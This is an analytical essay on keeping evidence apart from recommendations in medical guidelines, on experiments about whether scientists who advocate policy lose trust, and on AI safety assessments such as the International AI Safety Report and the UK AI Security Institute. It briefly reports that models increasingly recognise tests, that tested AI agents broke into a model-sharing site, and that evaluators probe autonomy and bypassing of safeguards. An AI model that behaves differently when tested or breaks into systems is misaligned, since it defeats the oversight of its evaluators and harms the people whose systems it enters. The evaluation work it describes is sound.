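The first two rows compare warfarin with aspirin and have the same moderate certainty. Their recommendations differ in strength because the balance of benefit and harm differs. In the last row, which compares warfarin with no treatment, the weighted benefit still exceeds the harm. But the gain is small, and these mostly young and healthy patients would need blood tests and changes to their daily lives. A patient who thinks a stroke is less than 1.6 times (8 divided by 5) as bad as a bleed would be better off refusing warfarin, even without counting those burdens.

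### Strong advice from weak evidence

Low-certainty evidence usually leads to a conditional recommendation, because people react differently to uncertain benefits and harms. Neumann tells doctors to be suspicious when a panel makes a strong recommendation from such evidence and to look for the reason, though a strong recommendation is sometimes justified.

In 2010 the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, recommended against giving testosterone to men with prostate cancer. Studies suggested, with low certainty, that testosterone improves well-being in men who have too little of it. Indirect evidence, also of low certainty, suggested that it might help prostate cancer spread. A strong recommendation was still reasonable if the panel believed that virtually all informed men would refuse to risk spreading a cancer to feel somewhat better.

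The threshold formula from the invented drug trial shows how much the recommendation depends on that judgement. If the panel thinks that speeding up the cancer is 50 times as bad as missing the benefit, it should advise against testosterone whenever the probability of harm is above 1/51, or about 2%. Weak evidence can easily justify a probability above 2%, even though it can't establish that testosterone spreads prostate cancer. If the panel thought the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the same evidence would probably not support a strong recommendation in either direction.

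The panel also had to judge that almost all patients would agree, which is a factual claim and can be wrong. A man whose cancer was treated years ago, and who feels wretched without testosterone, might weigh the two risks very differently. Sometimes panels hardly know what patients want. The 2012 antithrombotic guideline discussed below covers women on long-term warfarin who hope to become pregnant. They can switch to injections before trying to conceive, or stay on warfarin, take frequent pregnancy tests and switch once they are pregnant. Its panel conditionally recommended waiting to switch, but Neumann thinks even the direction of that advice is open to question, because nobody knew which option informed women would choose.

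### Who speaks and who votes at Cochrane and NICE

GRADE separates the steps, but the same people can still carry out all of them. Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments, divides them more sharply. Its reviewers estimate effects and rate their certainty, but Cochrane instructs them in its handbook not to make recommendations, because that would require trade-offs between benefits, harms and costs that a review doesn't cover. So panels in a rich country and a poor one can start from the same review and recommend different things. Cochrane's division of labour is close to the one Jeffrey proposed.

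A Cochrane review makes no recommendations, so nobody has to vote on one. At least two reviewers extract the data separately and settle disagreements by discussion or asking a third person. Readers can send criticisms, which Cochrane can publish with the reviewers' reply.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has to go further, because its appraisals determine which treatments the health service in England pays for. The service must normally fund a treatment within three months of a positive recommendation, according to NICE's manual (2022, last updated March 2026).

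The company that makes the product supplies most of the evidence, and an external assessment group, usually a university team, checks it. An independent committee bases its recommendations on these groups' reports, according to NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*. The group can say that the company's assumptions are too optimistic and give its own estimate of the treatment's value for money. In this report's terms, it provides findings and conclusions but leaves the recommendation to the committee.

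At the committee's meeting, the company, the assessment group, and clinical and patient experts can speak and answer questions. The public can usually watch this part. Only committee members make the decision, in a closed session, normally by consensus and otherwise by a vote, and the minutes record which method they used. The published guidance explains how the committee dealt with disputes over the evidence, such as those between the company and the assessment group, but it doesn't normally identify members who disagreed with the result. Companies, patient groups and professional bodies that took part can appeal if they think NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or made a recommendation that was unreasonable given the evidence.

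This division lets policymakers change the values without changing the evidence. In December 2025 the UK government agreed to raise the price that NICE normally considers acceptable for an extra year of life in full health, from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. A drug that costs £33,000 per extra year moves from above the normal range to within it, and the assessment group doesn't have to change its report. If the group had also made a recommendation about the drug, it would have had to reverse that advice because of a policy it had no part in.

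NICE can keep the roles apart because it can pay a non-voting academic team to study the evidence for months. A medical society writing a guideline often depends on volunteers, and the people who know the evidence best may have produced it.

### The antithrombotic guideline experiment

The American College of Chest Physicians faced this problem with its guidelines on preventing and treating blood clots. For the ninth edition, published in 2012, it tried a compromise that Gordon Guyatt and colleagues had set out in 2010. Experts with conflicts of interest could help prepare, summarise and interpret the evidence, but they could not join the final discussion or the vote on any recommendation affected by their conflicts.

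The college turned down 13 of 150 nominees because they had too many financial conflicts of interest. A methodologist (a specialist in research methods) led each of the 14 chapters that contained recommendations, and this leader had to be free of conflicts. The deputy leader was an expert on the chapter's subject and was allowed to have conflicts.

The policy gave intellectual conflicts the same weight as financial ones. It defined intellectual conflicts as academic activities that could attach someone to a point of view and bias their judgement of a specific recommendation. Running a study directly relevant to the recommendation counted, as did holding a grant for one. Wolfe's newsletter would have counted under a published version of the definition that included commentary, but probably not under another that lists only original studies and grants. Under both versions, a conflict barred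 an expert only from the recommendations it concerned.

Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues, in *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*, analysed the declarations of 102 panellists on 431 recommendations. They found that 37 panellists (36%) had a serious intellectual conflict but no serious financial one on at least one recommendation, so a rule about money alone would have let them vote on it. These conflicts affected 63 recommendations, or about 15%.

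### What happened when people voted

Most recommendations never went to a formal vote. Panels that could not agree took nine questions to a conference in Atlanta in February 2011, where members from all the chapters voted anonymously on electronic handsets. The organisers repeatedly told members not to vote on questions where they had a conflict of interest, but they noticed that there seemed to be too many votes.

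Neumann, Akl and colleagues (2013), in *Low anonymous voting compliance with the novel policy for managing conflicts*, surveyed everyone who attended and searched the attendees' publications for undeclared conflicts. They could measure compliance on eight of the nine questions. On seven of them, between 5% and 33% of the people with conflicts abstained because of them. On the eighth, about specialised clinics for patients on blood thinners, one member called out "You are conflicted" to another who was speaking during the discussion, and all 14 people with conflicts abstained.

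The full results in Neumann's thesis suggest that many of these voters may not have realised, or may have chosen not to notice, that the rule applied to them, even though their votes look like widespread cheating. Across the eight questions, people with conflicts cast roughly 94 votes, and only about five of those people had declared the conflict in question. The declaration forms had asked panellists only about their own chapters, while the conference voted on questions from several. Some of the payments may also have been too old to count.

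The study also provides little evidence about opinions, because nearly all the undeclared conflicts it found were payments or research funding from companies and only two were intellectual.

Neumann and his co-workers thought the illegitimate votes could have changed two results, because they assumed that everyone with a conflict voted with the majority. On one question, the conference preferred warfarin and similar drugs to heparin injections for long-term treatment by ten votes, and 15 of the voters had conflicts. But nine of the 15 had ties only to makers of heparin, and one had ties only to a maker of warfarin. If these ten voted for their sponsors' products, removing them would have raised warfarin's margin from 10 to 18. Removing the other five, who had ties to both, would still have left warfarin ahead.

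The other question compared heparin with aspirin plus a compression device after orthopaedic surgery. Heparin won by nine votes. Of the voters with conflicts, four had ties only to aspirin's manufacturer, five only to makers of heparin, and nine to both. If those with ties to one side again voted for their sponsors' product, excluding all the voters with conflicts would have changed the result only if all nine with ties to both had voted for heparin. So the rule was clearly not followed, but this probably had little effect on the advice doctors received.

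### What the panellists thought of it

Neumann, Karl and colleagues (2013) interviewed 15 methodologists and leading subject experts for *Experiences With The Novel Policy For Managing Conflicts Of Interest*, and checked the results with four more. All ten subject experts had been sceptical of the policy before the work began. Afterwards six were more positive, and four still objected, mainly to the rule on intellectual conflicts.

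All the methodologists thought an intellectual conflict could cause bias, but only half of the subject experts did. One expert called the idea "just crap". Another complained that it made a scientist's research look like "an evil influence". Some pointed out that the methodologists had intellectual conflicts too, since many had built careers on GRADE or written systematic reviews, which the policy did not count as conflicts. This is a fair criticism, and three of the five people who ran the interview study, including Guyatt, acknowledged the same investment in GRADE.

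Most interviewees said that chapters had applied the ban on joining final discussions loosely. One methodologist admitted letting everyone keep commenting until the whole panel was happy. Even so, the ban caused many of the problems that full exclusion would have. Some experts felt so shut out that they never became fully involved, and in two of the 14 chapters the methodologist and the subject expert fell out so badly that they did not want to work on the guideline again.

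Almost everyone liked having a methodologist without conflicts of interest in charge. This may also have changed the advice. The share of strong recommendations fell from 64% in the previous edition to 33% in the ninth. Agoritsas, Neumann and colleagues (2017), in *Guideline conflict of interest management and methodology heavily impacts on the strength*, attribute the drop to both the handling of conflicts and the methods. The college changed both at once, so comparing the two editions can't show how much each contributed. Whether the drop made the guideline better depends on whether the strong recommendations in the earlier edition were justified.

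Restricting someone's role in one guideline doesn't end their influence elsewhere. The lead author of the eighth edition had a restricted role in the ninth because of his financial and intellectual conflicts. According to *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit*, a critical study of clot-prevention guidelines, he was first author of a Canadian guide for hospitals that appeared three months later. The critic says this guide, which the drug company Pfizer partly funded, exaggerates the benefit of heparin.

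Guideline groups still disagree about the right rule:

- The *European Association of Endoscopic Surgery Clinical Practice Guideline Protocol*, for a guideline on gallbladder inflammation, lets members with significant conflicts discuss the evidence but keeps them out of the final discussion and vote. It gives an auditor the job of enforcing this.
- The *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society* bar anyone who wrote a paper used as evidence from voting, but rely on members to declare it.
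- The panel behind *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults* told members about each speaker's conflicts and did not bar anyone from voting. But nobody could extract data from their own study or judge its quality.

The last arrangement restricts authors where their bias could do the most damage without being noticed. Other members can discount what a known enthusiast says in a meeting, but they may never notice if the enthusiast interprets their own trial generously.

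### Choices made before anyone votes

The antithrombotic policy restricted the final step most tightly, but the earlier steps can determine much of the result. Critics of any division between evidence and recommendations can point out that choosing the question, the outcomes and the thresholds each involves a value judgement of the kind philosophers call inductive risk.

A treatment can look good against one alternative and poor against another. The FDA's advisers on the birth control pill Yaz split partly over whether to compare it with pregnancy or with other pills.

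Which outcomes a panel counts can matter just as much. The dispute over heparin concerns clots in the leg veins that cause no symptoms and that doctors find only by scanning everyone. Suppose heparin prevents 40 such clots per 1,000 patients, only four of which would have caused symptoms, and causes six serious bleeds. A panel that counts every clot would weigh 40 prevented clots against six bleeds, while a panel that counts only clots with symptoms would weigh four against six. The two panels will probably make opposite recommendations, even though both have their numbers right.

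The threshold a panel sets for a worthwhile benefit can change the certainty rating itself, even when the data stay the same. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, tell panels to choose a target for the rating, meaning what they want to be certain about. Warfarin prevented nine strokes per 1,000 patients at moderate risk, with a confidence interval from 5 to 11. If the panel wants to know whether warfarin prevents any strokes at all, the whole interval is above zero and there is no reason to rate the evidence down for imprecision. If the panel thinks that preventing fewer than seven strokes isn't worthwhile, the interval includes both worthwhile and trivial effects, and the rating may fall.

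Under GRADE, panels make these choices openly and record them. The panel chooses outcomes by their importance to patients, states what its certainty rating refers to and publishes the values behind its recommendation. A reader who disagrees with the panel can then replace one judgement and see whether the recommendation changes, as with the factor of three for strokes. Cochrane lists recent GRADE guidance on how to define decision thresholds, so the working group evidently thinks this problem still needs attention.

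This is a good answer for any choice that appears in the table, but the table leaves out outcomes that nobody thought to list. Health professionals have sometimes overlooked outcomes that patients later said were important to them, and a reader who sees a table of strokes and bleeds may not think to ask about tiredness or fear. Making judgements explicit also doesn't protect a panel whose members all overlook the same thing.

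NICE deals with part of this by asking for objections early. Before an appraisal starts, NICE drafts a scope that sets out the question and what the appraisal will include, and its manual provides for a consultation on the draft and a workshop. At that stage, before the committee has seen the results or knows which side a change would help, a patient group can ask for a missing outcome to be added and a company can argue for a different comparison. But the company already knows what its own trials found, so it has a better idea than the patients of which changes are worth asking for.

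## Whether making recommendations costs scientists trust

At Cochrane and NICE, the people who assess the evidence don't make recommendations, so that others can apply their own values. A more practical argument for neutrality is that people believe advocates less. Researchers have tested this claim, mostly by studying how the public responds to climate scientists.

When an analyst recommends a warning on a drug, listeners may trust the analyst less, doubt the finding that the drug harmed more patients than the placebo, or change their minds about the warning. Any of these reactions can occur without the others. Suppose that 80 of 100 listeners believe the finding when the analyst only reports it, and 40 of them support a warning. If the analyst also argues for the warning, perhaps only 75 believe the finding, but 45 of them support a warning. Support has risen, though fewer people will believe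 the analyst about the next drug.

### A fictional scientist on Facebook

John Kotcher and colleagues published the most commonly cited experiment in 2017. One of them describes the method in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation. In the summer of 2014, they asked more than 1,200 American adults to read a short biography of Dave Wilson, an invented climate scientist, and one of his Facebook posts. The post had six versions, ranging from giving information to calling for a specific policy. One version supported limits on carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants, and another supported building more nuclear plants. The researchers then compared how credible readers of each version found Wilson and how much they trusted other climate scientists.

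*Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, a press release about the study, reports that five of the six versions did not harm the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues. The sixth, a post about nuclear power, lowered Wilson's own credibility. The proposal to limit emissions from coal plants was also specific but did not lower his credibility, which counts against PsyPost's interpretation that Americans object to specific proposals more than to general statements. Readers may have disliked nuclear power or thought that a climate scientist had no special knowledge of it.

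The study could easily have missed a small loss of credibility. If readers were divided equally among the versions, about 200 people saw each one. A study with groups of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations but will usually miss a difference of 0.15. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed it but warned that it was not "a green light" for scientists to say anything they liked (quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy*).

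Later experiments also suggest that the subject of the recommendation matters. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) found that a scientist who suggested education campaigns was more credible than one who only gave information, but a scientist who recommended regulations and mandates had no such advantage. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), almost 1,000 Dutch people read a text about replacing garden paving with plants, written in either a neutral or an advocating tone. Readers found the advocate more credible overall, and specifically more caring about society.

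Few people object to greener gardens, but a warning on a popular drug has opponents with money at stake, so it is probably more like the regulations in Beall's experiment. Even with those regulations, the scientist lost an advantage over the neutral speaker but did no worse than that speaker.

### Rallies and arrests

Taking part in a protest is a stronger commitment than recommending a policy. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) showed Americans profiles of two environmental scientists, only one of them an activist, and asked them to rate both. In the first experiment, with 491 people, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public lectures and talked to the media. Participants rated the activist as less competent (5.44 out of 7, compared with 5.65) and slightly more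 hypocritical, but they agreed with both scientists' comments about equally.

The activist in this experiment also told readers that there was no strong divide between the research and the activism. That gives readers a reason to question the research, so the small loss of trust may come from this admission and not from the rallies.

The second experiment had 636 participants. In it, police had recently arrested the activist for trying to block trains, while the other scientist taught, did research and organised lectures.

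| What readers rated | Scale | Teaching scientist | Arrested activist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist's expertise | 1–7 | 6.24 | 5.42 |
| Credibility of the scientist's findings | 0–10 | 8.15 | 6.71 |
| Their own intention to act | 0–10 | 6.99 | 6.31 |
| Trust in the scientist's field | 1–7 | 5.52 | 5.13 |

The activist's readers doubted the findings as well as the person. Their belief in the findings fell by 0.54 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.23 drop in their intention to use less energy or buy greener products. The loss of credibility was also larger among readers who did not call themselves activists, the people who most need persuading. They rated the arrested scientist's findings 1.8 points less credible than the teacher's, compared with 0.8 points for activist readers.

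These gaps probably exaggerate how much trust scientists lose through activism. The teaching scientist's profile included praise for being ready to answer questions openly and provide "evidence-based information", which the activist's profile left out, so part of the difference may come from that praise. The activism also involved blocking a railway, which few safety evaluators are likely to do.

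In another large experiment, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron had 2,856 Americans read about protests against oil and gas drilling (*Out of the labs and into the streets*, 2025). Some read about a scientist who endorsed the protest, some about one who joined it, and some about a protest with no scientist. The researchers expected the scientist's involvement to reduce support for drilling, but support did not change. Euronews (2025) reported that joining the protest did not affect how trustworthy readers found the scientist either.

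That second result doesn't necessarily contradict Thürmer and colleagues' finding, because the two teams made different comparisons. Dablander and colleagues compared a scientist who joined a protest with one who endorsed it. Both had already taken a side, so the experiment can't show how much trust a scientist loses by taking one.

### Saying that the science settles it

Scientists who recommend a policy can present it as one reasonable option or as something their research proves. *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* (Post and Bienzeisler, 2024) compared these two styles in German disputes over closing schools during the COVID-19 pandemic, banning domestic flights and shooting wolves near homes. The study had about 2,000 participants for each dispute. In the title, an "epistocrat" is someone who claims that scientific knowledge should decide a political question.

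Participants first gave their own views on the dispute, then read a short news story that quoted a scientist. For some, the scientist was a child psychiatrist who had found that young people were suffering under the restrictions. In one version of the story, he was an epistocrat who told politicians to "listen to the science" and keep schools open. In the other, he was an honest broker who saw good reasons to keep them open, but added that other people were still catching the virus and that society should discuss how to weigh these concerns. Both versions reported the same finding. Other participants read about an epidemiologist who wanted schools closed.

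The table shows how much more readers trusted the honest broker than the epistocrat, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Scientist's advice | Gain in trust in the scientist | Gain in trust in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open schools | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Close schools | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Keep domestic flights | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Ban domestic flights | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Shoot wolves | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Protect wolves | 0.37 | 0.33 |

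The gains for opening schools could easily be due to chance. The gain in trust in the scientist who wanted schools closed could be too, though that is a closer call. The other gains are small but clear, and they show that people judge the same evidence differently depending on how the scientist talks about policy.

Readers' existing opinions mattered at least as much. For each extra point of support for protecting wolves, readers trusted the evidence of the scientist who wanted to shoot wolves about half a point less. The broker's wording offset the loss of trust from roughly one extra point of support.

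The wording usually raised trust most among readers who disagreed with the advice. When the scientist wanted to keep domestic flights, the regression results imply that it raised trust by about 0.8 points among people fairly strongly in favour of restricting flights, and by only about 0.1 among people fairly strongly against it. This is probably the most useful result in these experiments for safety evaluators, who often need to convince people who would prefer a different answer.

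But the epistocrat also demanded a policy, while the broker proposed a discussion about it. Readers may have liked the broker's admission that other concerns mattered, or may simply have preferred a weaker demand. Pielke's honest broker would also have set out several options instead of arguing for one. Every version contained some policy advice, so the experiments can't show whether a scientist who gave none would have earned even more trust.

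An evaluator can use the broker's style and still make a clear recommendation by stating the value judgement behind it. Saying "the data prove that we must warn" hides that judgement, so a listener who disagrees with it can object only by disputing the data.

### A journal endorses a presidential candidate

The clearest evidence that taking sides can reduce trust comes from party politics. In 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for US president. Zhang (2023) tested the effect in an experiment with 4,260 responses. Some participants learned of the endorsement, while others read about the journal's new design.

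Trump supporters who learned that Nature had endorsed Joe Biden thought the journal was less informed about science and more biased on contentious issues than those who hadn't learned of it. They also asked for substantially fewer of the journal's articles on how well COVID-19 vaccines worked when Zhang offered them. This is stronger evidence of lost trust than the ratings, because people turned down information they could have used.

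Nature's endorsement of Biden also lowered Trump supporters' trust in US scientists, though considerably less than their trust in Nature, according to *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024). *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* (Pielke) reports that the effects on Biden supporters' trust were positive but small and mostly not statistically significant. The endorsement did little to change anyone's opinion of either candidate.

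Endorsing a presidential candidate differs from recommending a safety measure. A president decides on taxes, judges and foreign policy as well as science, and a journal's editors have no special knowledge of most of these. Readers can disagree with the endorsement without disputing any scientific finding, and they may reasonably see it as siding with the other party. A recommendation to put a warning on a drug concerns a subject the evaluator has studied and a product that people of both parties use, and listeners can ask which results support the warning.

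A safety recommendation can still become partisan. The US dispute over the vaccine committee has become much more partisan, and some listeners may now infer which side a speaker is on from a recommendation about childhood vaccines. Evaluators can't always prevent this, but they can avoid making it worse by not endorsing parties or candidates in their safety work.

### What the public says it wants

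Researchers have also asked people directly whether scientists should take part in policy. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Trust in scientists was moderately high, averaging 3.62 out of 5, and no country had low trust overall.

Only 23% of people disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, while about half agreed and around a quarter were neutral. Similarly, 21% disagreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy, and 19% disagreed even that scientists should communicate their findings to politicians. On this evidence, only about four more people in 100 object to advocacy than to communicating findings.

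Right-leaning people and conservatives were less keen than average on scientists' involvement. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 51% of US adults said scientists should take an active role in policy debates, including 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans. An evaluator who advises a government may therefore meet more resistance than the average suggests, depending on which party is in power.

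People who trusted scientists more also supported their involvement in policy more strongly, but this doesn't show that involvement builds trust, because people who already trust scientists may be happier to see them influence policy. The survey also ran online in almost every country, and in some it probably overrepresented educated people, who tend to approve of scientists' involvement.

The survey question also didn't name a policy, and someone who approves of advocacy in general may object when a scientist recommends a nuclear plant. The survey is good evidence that most people don't object in principle to scientists making recommendations, but the experiments are better evidence of how people react when they hear one.

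### Officials, executives and expert panels

Most participants in these studies were members of the public who read one short text about a stranger. A safety evaluator usually speaks to officials, executives or a panel of experts, who may have the full report and can ask questions. Experts can check a finding, so they may depend less on their impression of the speaker, but they may also be stricter about professional conduct. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes a fear that other scientists will question an advocate's objectivity. Surveys of the public can't show whether this fear is justified.

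Listeners who know the evaluator will have a better idea of the evaluator's motives. Americans often suspect the motives of scientists they don't know. In a 2016 Pew survey cited in *There is not one public* (2026), only 23% thought concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. An official who has worked with an analyst for ten years may judge the analyst's motives much more accurately, and may trust the analyst more or less as a result.

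People who hear from an evaluator repeatedly can also judge the evaluator's record. If an evaluator recommends three warnings and later data support all of them, people have good reason to take the fourth seriously. If the evaluator recommends a warning for every drug, people learn to ignore the advice. An experiment with a single text can't measure either effect.

A company that dislikes an evaluator's recommendation may also be able to punish the evaluator by hiring someone else or restricting access next time, even if it believes every finding. The AI evaluator METR, for example, depends on a small number of developers for early access to their models. Credibility ratings would not measure this loss of work or access.

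Evidence about officials is mostly anecdotal. Scientists signed a petition about the Strategic Defense Initiative, a US missile defence plan, and Pielke blames the petition for the failure to secure an independent expert assessment of the plan. If he is right, the scientists lost the chance to advise even though the public might have trusted them as much as before. But one case can't show how often this happens, or whether officials would have listened to a neutral assessment.

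In July, Keeble registered an experiment, *Do Policymakers Distinguish Correlation from Causation* (2026), that asks policymakers how credible a piece of evidence is and how willing they would be to rely on it. The experiment concerns their understanding of cause and effect, but the same questions would work for a drug trial or a test of an AI model. To test whether recommendations reduce trust, researchers could give half of the policymakers the findings alone and the other half the same findings with a recommendation. They would also need to ask whether the policymakers would invite the evaluator back.

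## Public AI assessments that make no recommendation

Governments have mostly asked for assessments of AI's dangers without advice on what to do about them. The International AI Safety Report summarises research but proposes no policies. The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models but does not certify them as safe. The EU's scientific panel can warn regulators about a model, but the European Commission decides what to do. Many of the people who do this work have strong opinions about AI. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the Report, argues for his in public.

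### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the Report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task.

According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people writes the Report, and outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then goes to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the Report assesses. The writers have full discretion over the content, including which comments to accept. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary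 for policymakers line by line.

The 2026 edition says it "does not make specific policy recommendations". It adds that the advisory panel gave only technical feedback and does not endorse any approach to regulation.

The contributors disagree widely about AI. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that it could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such predictions. Where the future is uncertain, the writers tend to list the possibilities. For example, they say progress up to 2030 could slow or stop because data or energy runs short, continue at its current pace, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

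This is roughly what Betz recommended to scientific advisers, and it has the weakness noted earlier. Hardly anyone could dispute a range that runs from a standstill to dramatic acceleration, but it gives a government little to plan with. To help with planning, the 2026 edition adds more specific scenarios and forecasts, based on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute.

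### Findings, conclusions and a little advice

The Report describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. These two losses are C1 and C2 in the threshold formula. The Report identifies both but leaves each government to decide how much worse one is than the other.

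Other statements in the opening pages of the 2026 edition are easy to sort into findings, conclusions and recommendations:

| Statement, in paraphrase | Kind |
|---|---|
| At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week | Finding |
| AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour | Finding that depends on a chosen standard |
| Dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release, partly because models increasingly recognise tests | Conclusion |
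| People must manage the risks effectively if AI is to reach its full potential | Recommendation, but a very general one |

The second statement depends on the word "reliably". Agents can sometimes complete longer tasks, so a lower standard, such as succeeding half the time, would have given a more impressive and more worrying number. The last statement says what people should do, but governments that support mandatory testing before release and governments that oppose it could both agree with it.

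Choosing the subject probably involved a larger value judgement. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves these out to focus on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Bengio writes in his foreword that the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation and that this avoids duplicating the work of a new United Nations (UN) panel. Still, a reader mainly worried about biased hiring software will learn less from this edition.

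About 50 pages of the Report describe ways to manage risk, including technical safeguards and company safety policies. Because it sets out options, the Report is closer to Pielke's honest broker than to his science arbiter.

### Bengio's two roles

In October 2025 Bengio advocated a specific policy on the Report's subject by signing a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

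His other public remarks have been milder. Shortly before an AI summit in India in February 2026, he said AI was advancing much faster than ways to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. In September he spoke as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, after agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* quotes him as saying the case raised "serious questions" about how companies train AI agents.

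A disclaimer in the Report says that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, Bengio, but also that he has "ultimate responsibility" for it and oversaw its development from beginning to end. The antithrombotic guideline barred experts with conflicts of interest from leading its chapters. By that standard, Bengio could have advised on the Report but not chaired it.

Other features of the Report protect it better than the disclaimer does. The reviewers include companies that would object to exaggerated claims about their products and researchers who doubt the more dramatic predictions. The Report also makes no recommendation, so there is no vote on one for the chair to influence. He can still affect the choice of subjects, writers and emphasis, which is harder for readers to check.

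If Bengio's opinions had shaped the text, one would expect its debatable choices to tend to make AI look more alarming. Of the two choices discussed above, narrowing the scope drew attention to the dangers he campaigns about, but counting only tasks that agents complete reliably made AI look less capable. Two examples are too few to establish whether the text is biased, but a critic could examine more choices in this way without relying on what Bengio says elsewhere.

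At a UN event in September, Bengio, an advocate for precaution, also separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. Gulf News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that he warned against "shouting very loudly", because someone else can shout too. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the same panel, took a similar view, saying that "investing in fear" was not very helpful.

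Readers who dislike the proposed ban may still trust the Report less because Bengio chairs it, much as Trump supporters trusted Nature less after it endorsed Biden. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on Bengio and the Report. Separating his two roles probably protects the Report's accuracy better than its reputation.

Others can still describe an assessment as making recommendations when it makes none. The UN panel's experts wrote in September that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That sentence is a conclusion, but dpa-AFX reported in its headline that the panel had called for stronger safeguards.

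### How governments received the Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) says that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel. The 29 include China, the UK and India but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Leaving out recommendations may make it easier for rival governments to take part, but it was not enough to bring in the United States.

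The United States belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which ten members compare methods for testing AI. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has "re-focused" on the science of evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Governments may find it easier to cooperate on measurement than to agree on the dangers of AI, but measurement is a narrower subject.

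Ministers who welcomed the Report took different things from it. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says that a shared understanding of AI will build trust and enable adoption. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, uses another foreword to draw attention to "if-then" commitments, which are promises to take a specific precaution if a model reaches a specific capability level. He also links safety to fair access to computing power for poorer countries. Both ministers could endorse the Report because it made no recommendations.

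Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026), likewise presents the main findings and repeats that the Report makes no specific recommendations. These responses show that governments were comfortable with the Report, but they are weak evidence that it changed any decision.

### What the UK institute tests

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department. Its job is to give governments evidence about the most advanced AI systems, and it also gives feedback to the companies that make them. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, describes four areas of testing:

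- **Misuse:** whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon.
- **Societal impacts:** whether it could manipulate people's beliefs or give them harmful advice.
- **Autonomy:** whether it could carry out long series of actions in ways that limit human oversight.
- **Safeguards:** whether users could get round the protections the developer has added.

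In the simplest tests, the model answers a set of questions and another AI model marks the answers, using instructions from human experts. In more realistic tests, an AI agent might have to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text. Experts also try to get dangerous help from a model. In "uplift" studies, the institute compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

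The institute cannot run every test before a release date, so it described a three-tier system. Automated tests take a few days, and a worrying result leads to one or two weeks of more careful work. If that also raises concerns, experts may spend several more weeks on the model. But an early test could miss a dangerous model. If the automated tests detected only 80 of every 100 dangerous models, the institute would overlook the other 20 even if its later tests were perfect.

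A more sensitive first-tier test catches more dangerous models but also sends more harmless ones for expensive checks, so deciding how sensitive to make it is a judgement about inductive risk.

### Why the institute does not call a model safe

The institute said it did not certify models because the science was "too nascent" for evaluators to give confident assurances that a system is safe. A skilled attacker might adapt a model or give it new tools, and the institute said it had a long way to go before it could claim to find the full extent of what a model can do. On this view, better methods might one day make certification possible.

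Its neutrality is also limited. When it finds an attack that gets past a model's safeguards, it can tell the developer what to fix, which is advice. It also concentrates on the risks that could do the greatest harm, and that choice depends on values as well as evidence.

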